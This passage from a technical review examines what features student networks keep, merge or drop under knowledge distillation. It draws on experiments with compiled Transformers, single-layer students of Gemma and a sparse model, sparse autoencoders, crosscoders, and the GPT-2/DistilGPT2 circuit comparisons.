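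Busbridge and colleagues' results also bear on the student that was as wide as its teacher. When they trained students larger than their teachers, the students at first had lower loss than the teachers on real text. With enough distillation tokens, the students' loss rose until it matched the teachers'. They explain that a student able to represent the teacher's function will eventually reproduce it if it sees the teacher's outputs on enough text. These runs used between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. Even the shortest used about 16 times as many tokens as Sarkar and Deka's runs, so the loss of Sarkar and Deka's widest student would probably have fallen much further with more training.

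### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Sarkar and Deka used only one teacher, but the choice of teacher also affects a student's loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helped a student up to a point and then made it worse, an effect called the capacity gap. In every comparison, the divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher got larger. The teacher's loss on text is the only property of the teacher in their formula, so teachers of different sizes with equal loss have the same effect.

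*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size alone determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when each teacher has the best balance of size and training data for its computing budget. More generally, the best teacher also depends on the student's training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from their results, since a student with a larger training budget may learn best from a different teacher. The capacity gap therefore depends on more than how many features the student can fit.

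To explain the effect, Busbridge and colleagues analysed a simple model in which networks are sums of independent component functions. The teacher can use the first few functions on a list, and a smaller student can use fewer. Each network also has a limit on its overall magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients.

Suppose that the target is the sum of four functions, each with a coefficient of 1, and that both networks have a maximum magnitude of 1. A teacher that can use only the first function gives it a coefficient of 1. A student that can also use only that function copies the teacher perfectly, so both are at a distance of √3, or 1.73, from the target. A better teacher uses all four functions, but must give each a coefficient of 1/2 to stay within its limit. This reduces the teacher's distance from the target to 1. The student can still use only the first function,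 and it now copies a coefficient of 1/2 instead of 1, so its distance rises to 1.80.

Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in small trained networks on a synthetic task. A student's performance first improved and then worsened as its teacher became wider, or as a teacher of fixed width trained on more data. The effect appeared only when the task mixed examples that were easy for the student to learn with harder ones.

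Sarkar and Deka's theory explains part of this. A larger teacher presumably has more features, so a student of fixed width would drop more of them and diverge further from the teacher. But the theory does not explain why the student would get worse at predicting text. If the additional features are the least important, the student should keep the same features as before and predict about as well. In the simple model of Busbridge and colleagues, the student gets worse because the teacher changes how strongly it expresses the functions they share, which a count of dropped features cannot capture.

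Busbridge and colleagues also examined where the predictions of a student with 198 million parameters differed most from the teacher's. They trained the student on about 20 tokens per parameter and compared its confidence, the probability it gave to its top choice, with the teacher's. When the student was confident, the two agreed closely. When it was less confident, its confidence was systematically lower than the teacher's, and the gap grew with the size of the teacher. The student did worst on the predictions about which the teacher was most confident. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that small students have difficulty learning rare events. That would fit with the loss of rare features, although confidence can't be used to identify which features a student is missing. Part of the mismatch was due to insufficient training, because increasing the student's training from about 4 billion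 to 128 billion tokens moved its confidence closer to the teacher's for every size of teacher they tested.

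## Distillation experiments in which the teacher's features are known

Sarkar and Deka could only estimate their teacher's features, and they did not look for any of them in a student. Other researchers have used teachers whose units they could identify beforehand, so they could look for each unit in the student. In some experiments they wrote the teacher's program themselves, and in others they treated the teacher's neurons as the units. The students packed some units, blended others and dropped some. However, the most realistic of these experiments distilled only one layer of a language model.

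### Teachers compiled from programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a Transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the network's activations. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Of the 14 dimensions in its network's activations, 12 hold the inputs, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

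To compress this network, Lindner and colleagues froze its weights and trained a single matrix that maps the activations to a narrower space and back. The loss combined the error in the final output with the squared error in each layer's output. The compressed network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as the original did with 14. At 8 dimensions, the variables needed for the answer mostly had their own dimensions, while the inputs for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, had disappeared. The inputs for position in the sequence overlapped, as toy models predict for sparse features that never occur together. The input for x partly overlapped the marker for x, which carries nearly the same information.

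The network compressed from a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original network stored each token's target position as a row of on/off values, one for each possible position, while the compressed network seems to have stored it as a single number. A researcher looking for the original directions in the compressed network would have counted them as lost, even though the network still had the information.

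*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applied a similar method to programs that sort or reverse a sequence. The study estimated that the reversal network, which had 45 dimensions, needed only 12 features, and that the sorting network needed 10. When the networks had fewer dimensions than roughly these numbers, they lost features and then stopped working, instead of packing the features into overlapping directions. This is probably because these programs use most of their features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere with each other.

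### A sparse layer distilled into a dense one

Compiled networks are tiny, and they don't learn their features from text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, using a method that made its neurons easy to interpret. Only the 8 most active of each layer's 8,192 neurons contribute to the output on each token. The average neuron is therefore active on about 0.1% of tokens, which pushes it to specialise. One neuron in the middle layer responds to phrases such as "learned a hard lesson" and is active on 0.03% of tokens.

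Another language model described each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on text.

The teacher in the distillation experiment was the block of neurons in the middle layer. The student was a block of 1,024 neurons with no limit on how many could be active. Korznikov and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps to match the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the only loss. Its normalised error was 0.078, so it missed about 8% of the variation in the teacher's output.

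They also trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates a layer, on the same layer. It had as many neurons as the teacher and the same limit of 8 active at a time, so it was in effect a full-size student. Its error was only 0.01, but it did not copy the teacher exactly. On average, the closest match to a teacher neuron's output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.71, and the closest match to its input weights 0.56. Some differences between the smaller student and the teacher may therefore not be due to the student's size.

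To trace teacher neuron t_i into the smaller student, Korznikov and colleagues gave each student neuron s_j a share

a(s_j | t_i) ∝ average activation of s_j on tokens where t_i is active

and scaled the shares to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons held 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons made up 80% of a typical student neuron's total. The second figure nearly follows from the first, because 8,192 teacher neurons with 20 links each give an average of 160 links per student neuron.

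The teacher neurons that share a student neuron can be unrelated. In one student neuron, the four teacher neurons with the largest shares predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

### Packed, merged or lost

The student could use the same neurons for several features without merging them, because each teacher neuron could still have its own recognisable combination of about 20 student neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compared these combinations using a distance that is 0 when two teacher neurons have identical shares and 1 when they have no student neurons in common. The average distance was 0.29 for pairs active together at least 30 times as often as chance, and 0.44 for pairs active together less often than chance.

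This suggests that the student mostly packed the features, with some merging of those that occur together. A fully merged pair would have a distance of 0, and the average is well above that. But the measure produces some of the extra overlap, because two teacher neurons that were always active on the same tokens would have a distance of 0 even if the student represented them separately. The distance of 0.44 is also surprisingly low, since it means teacher neurons that are seldom active together still have 56% of their shares in common. Some student neurons are probably active on a wide range of text and so receive a share from almost every teacher neuron.

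For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues also averaged the teacher's weight vectors, giving more weight to teacher neurons with larger shares. The cosine similarity between this average and the student neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. This similarity could reflect the averaging that Şimşek and colleagues found in small networks, but packing can also produce averages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each neuron had input weights of about 0.34 for its 11 or so features and close to zero for the rest. Its weight vector therefore had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the average of those features' directions, yet the network computed all 100 functions separately.

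Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many teacher neurons the student lost, and their mapping could not show it. The shares always add up to 1, so even a lost teacher neuron would have a full set of shares, from whichever student neurons were active on the same tokens.

The overall error can't answer the question either. Suppose that the teacher neurons contribute independently to the output, in proportion to 1 divided by their rank. A student that reproduced the strongest 47% perfectly and dropped the rest would have an error of 0.078. A student that kept every neuron with some noise could have the same error. (About 3.5% of the neurons in the teacher's model are almost never active, so losing them would make no difference.)

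### Counting copied neurons in Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, counted how many teacher neurons had a close match in the student. Their teacher was layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary language model from Google. The layer has 10,240 gated neurons, each of which computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the results. The students had the same design, with between 1,280 and 10,240 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained them on about 330 million tokens to minimise the squared error between their output and the layer's.

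A teacher neuron counted as matched if its input weights and its output weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same student neuron.

| Student neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Matches per 100 student neurons | How well activation energy predicts a match (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73 | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56 | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25 | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7 | 0.94 |

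The widest student had room to copy every teacher neuron, which would have reduced its error to zero, but it left more than a quarter of them unmatched. A missing match therefore does not prove that a student lacked room. A match at a threshold of 0.7 also does not prove that the student has a separate copy of that neuron, because a student neuron halfway between two perpendicular teacher neurons has a cosine of 0.71 with each and could count as a match for both. A threshold of 0.9 rules this out, and at that threshold the widest student matched 52.2% of the teacher's neurons.

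The narrower students did not use all their neurons to copy the strongest teacher neurons. If they had, there would have been nearly 100 matches per 100 student neurons at every width, as in the best solutions Şimşek and colleagues found for very small students. The narrowest student matched only about 92 teacher neurons but still reproduced 85% of the variance in the layer's output, probably mostly with neurons that each blend several teacher neurons.

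The share of variance that the students failed to reproduce rose from 0.023 at full width to 0.152 at one eighth of that width. It grew by a factor of about 1.9 with each halving, close to the doubling expected when a network keeps all its features with more overlap. This is weak evidence that the students did so, because the widest student's error comes entirely from imperfect training, and the theory that predicts doubling concerns a shortage of dimensions rather than neurons.

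### Which neurons the student copies

Of the predictors Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, activation energy, the average of a neuron's squared activation, best predicted whether a neuron had a match. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen matched neuron has more energy than a randomly chosen unmatched one, where 0.5 is chance. Energy predicted matches better in narrower students.

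Shabalin and Piotrowski say this agrees with the prediction that networks represent the most frequent features, but energy combines frequency with strength. A neuron active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 1 has the same energy as one active on 0.01% of tokens with a strength of 10. Energy also leaves out the length of the neuron's output vector, which affects how much the squared error would rise if the student dropped the neuron. The result shows that narrow students preferentially keep strong neurons, but it doesn't show that rarity alone makes a neuron likely to be dropped.

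Shabalin and Piotrowski tested frequency more directly with a transcoder for one layer of a Qwen model with 131,584 neurons. The transcoder matched only 25.6% of them, and it was more likely to match those that were active often (AUC 0.79). When they initialized its input weights close to those of the teacher's neurons, it matched 44.0%, and frequency became a much weaker predictor (AUC 0.63). At least part of the preference for frequent neurons therefore came from the random initialization. The transcoder could also use only 32 features on each token, far fewer than the neurons active in the teacher, so its width alone does not explain the neurons it missed.

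The amount of training data can also determine which neurons a student learns. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) trained students on a teacher with 100 neurons whose output weights fell with rank. They calculated that a student can learn neuron i only if

(n/d) v_i² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold. Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, v_i is the neuron's output weight, Δ is the variance of noise added to the teacher's answers, and ε is the best achievable error with that much data. If v_i is proportional to 1/i, learning twice as many neurons takes about four times as much data.

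When there was enough data to learn more teacher neurons than a student had neurons, the student's error fell with width at the rate expected if it learned only the strongest teacher neurons, as many as it had neurons of its own. Nguyen and Barbier inferred this pattern of learning from the error curves. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) had earlier reported that each neuron added to a narrow student specialised to another teacher neuron. With too little data, students as wide as the teacher did worse than narrower ones because they fitted noise. Even with plenty of data, the full-width student failed to learn about 5% of the teacher's neurons, all among the weakest.

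### Neurons that survive without a copy

A student can reproduce what a teacher neuron does without having a similar neuron. To look for such cases in Gemma, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified the 32 most active teacher neurons on each token. For each teacher neuron, they measured the layer's output along that neuron's output vector and compared tokens where the neuron was among the 32 with all other tokens. They divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation and called the result the separation. They counted a neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70% of the teacher's separation.

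By this test, the student with 2,560 neurons represented about 16% of the teacher's neurons. This includes about 9% of the teacher's neurons that also had a match in the student's weights, under a more lenient threshold than the one in the table, and 7% that had no such match. Counting only similar weights would therefore have missed almost half of the neurons that the student represented.

Neuron 4300 in the teacher, for example, is active on the opening bracket of an aside. No student neuron has closely matching weights, and the one that responds to opening brackets before citations pushes the output in the wrong direction. The student gets most of neuron 4300's effect from other punctuation neurons, including one for dashes. Neuron 4300 was among the teacher's top 32 neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens where the dash neuron was most active. The dash neuron also helps to reproduce several other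 teacher neurons. This is closer to merging than to packing, because one student neuron stands in for several teacher neurons that tend to be active together, while other student neurons partly correct the result.

The student may have kept some information about the other 84%. Shabalin and Piotrowski predicted each teacher neuron's activation from the student's neurons, with a median R² of 0.86 for neurons with a match, 0.62 for those represented without a match, and 0.53 for those that were neither matched nor represented but had similar energy. However, even a layer with random weights would carry a lot of information about its input, so an untrained student might also do fairly well. Running the same regression on an untrained student would show how much of the 0.53 comes from distillation.

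### What one layer leaves out

Both single-layer experiments reduce the number of neurons inside a layer but leave its input and output at their original size, which is 256 dimensions in the children's-story model and 2,560 in Gemma. The students therefore have fewer neurons for computing features but the same number of dimensions for storing them. Sarkar and Deka's students had fewer of both.

The students also receive the teacher's own activations as input. In a whole distilled model, each layer gets its input from the student's earlier layers. A feature missing from that input may be impossible to compute later, though a later layer might make up for something an earlier one lost. Neither can happen when a researcher distils one layer in isolation.

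The loss is another important difference. Squared error penalises errors in every part of a layer's output according to their size, whereas the usual distillation loss penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma's layers and trained a linear correction to the output. This reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. A student trained on squared error may therefore use neurons to reproduce parts of the output that hardly affect the next-word prediction, and drop a weak neuron that does affect it.

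Squared error may also encourage the student to drop features, as it did when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used it to train their 50-neuron network. The number of copied neurons in Gemma might differ under another loss, even at the same width. Neither single-layer study reports how much the language model's predictions change when the student replaces the original layer.

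## What is found inside distilled language models

In the single-layer experiments, researchers knew the teacher's neurons and could look for each one in the student. Nobody has a list of the features that a whole language model such as GPT-2 uses, so researchers can't check which ones its distilled version keeps. They instead estimate features with probes and sparse autoencoders, or compare whole attention heads and layers. Any of these methods can make a merged feature look intact or a surviving feature look lost.

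### Probes and merged features

A linear probe can score very well on a feature that the student has merged with another. Suppose features a and b are each on 10% of the time, and when one is on, the other is also on 95% of the time. A student that has merged them keeps only their sum, a + b. A probe that predicts a whenever this sum is above zero is wrong only when b occurs alone, which happens on 0.5% of inputs, so its accuracy is 99.5%. On inputs with exactly one of the two features, the same probe is right half the time, no better than guessing. The probes that Sarkar and Deka used for broad concepts could not rule out this kind of merging.

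A probe can also succeed on a network that never learned the feature. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which a probe for castling rights scored 0.89 on a model with random weights that received transcripts of chess games. It succeeded because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript. A successful probe therefore shows that information is accessible, but not that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the feature inside the network and observe a change in behaviour.

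### Dictionaries that miss, split and absorb features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a property to look for, but the features it finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. These counts differed even though the language model was the same, so a difference in feature counts between a teacher and a student could come from the autoencoders alone.

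Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency in the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because the rest of its entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

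Toy models predict that a student without room for all of its teacher's features drops the rare ones first. An autoencoder would probably miss those features even if the student had kept them, so their absence from the autoencoder's dictionary does not show that the student dropped them. Several entries can also jointly represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state together identify New York City.

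An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. Shi and colleagues report a test with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, where some features were much more frequent than others. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most frequent features.

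An autoencoder's training objective can favour the wrong dictionary entries. In an example that Shi and colleagues take from Makelov and colleagues, the data contain two features, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. Splitting a feature that has no finer parts can therefore lower the autoencoder's training loss.

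A dictionary can also lower its penalty by absorbing one feature into another. Suppose that a network represents "European city" and "Paris" along perpendicular directions w_1 and w_2, each of length 1, and that "Paris" occurs only with "European city". On a text about Paris, the activation is w_1 + w_2. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. An entry along (w_1 + w_2)/√2 reproduces the same activation with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty uses this combined entry for Paris and the w_1 entry for all other European cities. Its "European city" entry stays at zero on texts about Paris, although the network still represents Paris as a European city.

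The combined entry points in exactly the same direction as a merged feature would, so finding one in a student's dictionary is not enough to show merging. A researcher also has to check whether the student's activations vary along w_1 − w_2, since that variation disappears only if the network itself has merged the two features.

### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reduces the dependence on dictionary size by weighting each entry by its activity. Let s_i be the share of an autoencoder's total activation, summed over many inputs, that belongs to entry i. The effective number of features is

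F = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i)

Four equally active entries give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the layer's width, m, gives the number of effective features per dimension. In the study, a value above 1 counts as superposition.

The study tested the measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Effective counts from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with counts calculated directly from the networks' weights. In another test, the effective count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. The study therefore recommends comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings and not treating F as a literal number of features.

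The main drawback of using the effective count, F, to study distillation is that rare features hardly affect it. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active, but the effective count was 5,600. (A figure in the same study gives about 10,000.) Suppose a teacher has 1,000 equally active features and another 1,000 that are each a hundredth as active. Its effective count is about 1,057. A student that drops all the rare features has an effective count of 1,000, so it loses half the features while F falls by only about 5%.

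A fall in F, the effective feature count, is also hard to interpret because it could come from dropping features, merging them, or activity becoming more uneven across the same features. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can also lower the count. In small networks it did so by up to half, with the sharpest falls in narrow ones. A student trained with more dropout than its teacher could therefore have a lower count for reasons other than its size.

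### Separating packing, merging and dropping

Carefully chosen inputs could reveal more than a count. A researcher could take two of the teacher's features, a and b, find inputs that differ only in these features, and compare the student's activations on them. If the two features compete for one dimension, the earlier two-feature example predicts these patterns:

| Inputs compared | Packed in opposite directions | Merged | Only b kept |
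|---|---|---|---|
| a alone and neither | Different | Different | Same |
| a alone and b alone | Different | Same | Different |
| Both and neither | Same | Different | Different |

In a real layer, other features would blur these contrasts, and features can be packed at angles other than 180 degrees. The decoder comparing the activations would have to be nonlinear, because a linear one can miss packed features. An untrained student would serve as a baseline for how much information survives without learning.

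Next, the researcher would edit the difference between a and b inside the student and check whether the output changes as it does in the teacher. The researcher would also use a student as large as the teacher as a control, since even the full-size students of Pythia-410M and of the Gemma layer did not match their teachers exactly.

The inputs in the middle row of the table are the hardest to obtain. Merging two features is useful when they nearly always occur together, so texts containing only one of them are scarce.

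### How GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 continue a sequence

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the attention heads and layers that a teacher and its student use for a particular task. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million. The main task was to continue a sequence of numerals scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

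The researchers measured performance by the logit of the correct next numeral minus the logit of the last numeral in the prompt. The average difference was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2, so GPT-2 rated the correct numeral about 450 times as likely as the last one, and DistilGPT2 about 43 times. To test a component's importance, they replaced its activations with averages from scrambled prompts and measured how far the logit difference fell.

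Three of the teacher's important heads had recognisable counterparts in the student. One detects the numerals, another moves information about them to the end of the text, and a third helps produce the next numeral. The student had no counterpart for a fourth head, whose removal reduced the teacher's logit difference by 27.8%. The last two columns of the table give the percentages in logits.

| Role of the head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 | GPT-2, in logits | DistilGPT2, in logits |
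|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numerals | 33.2% | 87.7% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moving numerals | 41.6% | 72.8% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Finding the next numeral | 34.9% | 77.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Detecting similar items | 27.8% | No counterpart | 1.7 | No counterpart |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components and lacks the teacher's backups. Part of the contrast arises because the student starts at 3.75 logits and the teacher at 6.11, so the same loss in logits is a larger percentage for the student. For the head that moves numerals, the student's and teacher's losses in logits are almost equal.

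DistilGPT2 also has half as many components as GPT-2. Across all heads and feed-forward blocks, removing one component reduced the logit difference by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2. In logits, the average reductions were roughly 0.19 and 0.48, a ratio of about 2.6. Spreading the same total effect over half as many components would give a ratio of 2, so most of DistilGPT2's greater fragility may come from its smaller size.

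A similar contrast occurs between undistilled models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron that responds to French text from each of two Pythia models. The loss rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Lost heads and combined layers

The evidence that the student lacks a counterpart to the teacher's "similar member detection" head is stronger than the evidence that it lacks the feature the head encodes. The head's name comes from earlier work, and Haskins and Adams found that it mainly encodes the previous numeral in the sequence. A probe on the values of attention heads predicted that numeral with 18.2% accuracy at this head, in the teacher's second layer. In the student, accuracy peaked at 16.9% in the fifth of its six layers. Both scores are low, but they suggest that the student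 may have much of the same information at a later stage.

A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that contains its neurons. Haskins and Adams conclude that the block in the student's fifth layer has merged the functions of the blocks in the teacher's tenth and eleventh layers. The student's block resembled both, with similarities of 0.634 for the tenth layer and 0.687 for the eleventh. They calculated these similarities by taking the three main directions of variation in each block's activations, comparing corresponding directions, and averaging the absolute cosines. The correct numeral also emerged at these layers in both networks.

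The similarities are consistent with that conclusion, since they are close to the 0.71 expected from an even blend of two perpendicular directions. They are also consistent with two teacher blocks that do nearly the same thing, in which case the student would only have removed a repetition. Comparing the two teacher blocks with each other would help to distinguish these cases, but only teacher–student pairs were compared. The three main directions also summarise a whole block, which may carry many features, so they cannot show whether any two features have become indistinguishable. A network with half as many layers has to do more in each layer, but it can do so without losing any distinction between features.

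Another teacher block pushed the output towards the wrong answer, the last numeral already given. Removing this block raised the teacher's logit difference by 0.146. The closest matches among the student blocks that Haskins and Adams discuss had similarities of only 0.24 and 0.36 to it. If the student did drop this function, doing so helped it on this task, although the block may be useful on other tasks.

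A student can have attention heads that resemble its teacher's and still fail at the task. Haskins and Adams also gave the models unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, so the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 scored the correct name 3.26 logits above the wrong one, while DistilGPT2 scored the wrong name slightly higher. DistilGPT2 had heads with the same general attention patterns as GPT-2's. One that attends to the previous token was almost identical, but the head that copies the name to the end of the sentence attended to the correct name much less strongly than in GPT-2.

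Haskins and Adams combine the similarity of matched components and their relative influence on the task into an alignment score with a maximum of 1. The score can be high even when the student fails. When number words replaced numerals, GPT-2's logit difference was 3.81 and DistilGPT2's was −1.64, so the student preferred the wrong answer. The alignment score was still 0.94, compared with 0.95 for numerals. One likely reason is that the score counts two components as agreeing when neither has much influence.

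### The BERT and Llama pairs

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the analysis on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter student called Minitron. DistilBERT, like DistilGPT2, had no recognisable head for similar items. Removing its numeral-detection head eliminated its entire logit difference, compared with a loss of 6.6% in BERT. But these two models were already poor at the task, with logit differences of 0.49 and 1.17, so a small change in logits becomes a large percentage.

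A feed-forward block in BERT and its counterpart in DistilBERT had an activation similarity of 0.93, close to the maximum. Removing this block from each model reduced the logit difference by 77% in BERT but only 5% in DistilBERT. DistilBERT hardly relied on the block for this task, so comparing activations alone would have missed this difference.

In the Llama pair, the student did slightly better than the teacher on numeral sequences but was still more fragile. Removing one component lowered its performance by 2.2% on average, against 0.84% for the teacher. Eight of its components each accounted for at least 20% of its performance, compared with two of the teacher's. Haskins and Adams did not trace individual functions from teacher to student in these larger models.

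All three students have half as many layers as their teachers but the same width and the same number of attention heads per layer. Comparing them with their teachers therefore cannot test the prediction that a narrower layer drops or merges features. If a student lacks one of its teacher's functions, the cause could be too few steps of computation, too few neurons in total, or training that never produced the function.

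The students' starting weights complicate the comparison further. Minitron's developers made it by keeping 16 of Llama's 32 layers and then distilling on 94 billion tokens. Some of its similarity to Llama therefore comes from copying, and some of what it lost may come from pruning. Haskins and Adams describe the data and loss functions used to train DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT but not their starting weights. If these students also began with copies of teacher layers, as some shallow students do, a close match between a student head and a teacher head could be left over from the start of training.

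### Combinations of words that affect the output

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, studied how combinations of input words affect a model's output. They defined a score v as the log-odds of the correct answer, based on the average probability of its tokens. They then masked different sets of words and calculated how much each combination adds beyond its parts. For the words "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, this interaction is

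I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

where the other words are masked in all four cases. Larger combinations follow the same pattern, and a sentence with n words has 2^n − 1 interactions.

The experiments covered three model families. In the GPT-2 family, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest student had 0.1 billion. With all six distillation methods, a few interactions accounted for more of the total effect after distillation than before. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did not produce the same concentration. Wang and colleagues conclude that students learn the teacher's strongest interactions and discard others.

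The overlap between the models gives only limited support for this conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured how many interactions were among the strongest 10% in both the teacher and the student. Two random selections of that size would share 10% of their interactions.

| Student | Overlap before distillation | Overlap after distillation, by method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 23.1% to 27.0% |
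| OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 21.5% to 26.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6% to 31.6% |

Distillation usually raised the overlap between the teacher's strongest interactions and the student's, though one method slightly lowered it for the OPT student. Even after distillation, at least two thirds of the teacher's strongest interactions were not among the student's strongest.

The evidence that students discard interactions also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured strength. They divided every interaction by the largest one for the same input. If distillation doubled the largest interaction and left the rest unchanged, the others would appear to shrink by half. Distillation could therefore make the interactions more concentrated by strengthening a few rather than removing many.

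These students were already trained language models before distillation, and their size did not change, so limited capacity cannot by itself explain a change that occurred during distillation. Interactions also differ from features, because they describe how words affect the output, not how the network represents them. A student could lose an interaction but keep every feature involved if its later layers stopped combining those features.

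### Dictionaries shared by several models

Autoencoders trained separately on a teacher and a student can divide the same features differently, which makes their dictionaries hard to compare. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary shared by several models. Each entry has a single activation on a given token but a separate direction vector for each model. If the vector is long in one model and nearly zero in the others, the feature appears to be specific to that model.

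In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used crosscoders to compare Qwen language models with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most features were shared, but some appeared only in the distilled versions, including features for checking a calculation and reconsidering an earlier step. Removing features linked to words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" made the distilled models less likely to produce those words but hardly changed the original models.

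The distilled versions therefore seem to have gained features, or at least new uses for existing ones. Each was the same size as the Qwen model it came from, so the gains did not require a wider network. Baek and Tegmark did not include DeepSeek-R1 in the comparison, so we cannot tell from their results which of the teacher's features the students lacked. Their crosscoder also used a sparsity penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model. According to Shi and colleagues, later work found that this kind of penalty had made some features seem exclusive to one model, but did not estimate how many.

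*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did include the teachers and used a crosscoder without that penalty. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores each token. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,536. One teacher had the same width, and the other two were 3,584 wide.

Distillation gave the student no new features in any of the three cases. It also removed none of the features that had been active at least 10 times in 3 million tokens. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%.

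The crosscoder assigned 42 features mainly to one of the two wider teachers and 30 mainly to the other, and distillation did not pass these on. The student still had them to some extent, with a 0.19 share of the length of their directions both before and after distillation. Because the crosscoder included both versions of the student, the teacher's share was 0.62. The student's directions were therefore roughly 30% as long as the teacher's, after a correction for width.

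The student was less than half as wide as these two teachers, so it may have lacked room for the missing features. But Yu and colleagues also found that training changed the student's activations by only 7% to 12% of their length, and barely changed its predictions in one of the two cases, so it is unclear whether the student lacked room for the features or never learned them. Comparing it with the teacher of equal width doesn't help, because that teacher had no features of its own for the student to learn.

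Yu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the distilled models that Baek and Tegmark had examined. The model may already have gained its reasoning features before the new round of distillation, which would help explain why Baek and Tegmark found new features and Yu and colleagues did not.

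## What happens to features that are rarely exercised

In the five-feature toy experiment, a rare feature lost its direction, and in larger toy networks the rare features that remained overlapped more with others. A crowded student should therefore represent rare features badly, if at all. A feature can also get little exercise during distillation because it is absent from the transfer data, or because it is often active but barely affects the teacher's output probabilities. In all these cases, leaving the feature out hardly raises the loss, so how the student represents it depends heavily on other factors, above all the student's initial weights.

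### How little a rare feature adds to the loss

A missing feature raises the average loss per token by

p × c

where p is its activation probability in the transfer data and c is the average cost, in nats, on the tokens where it is active.

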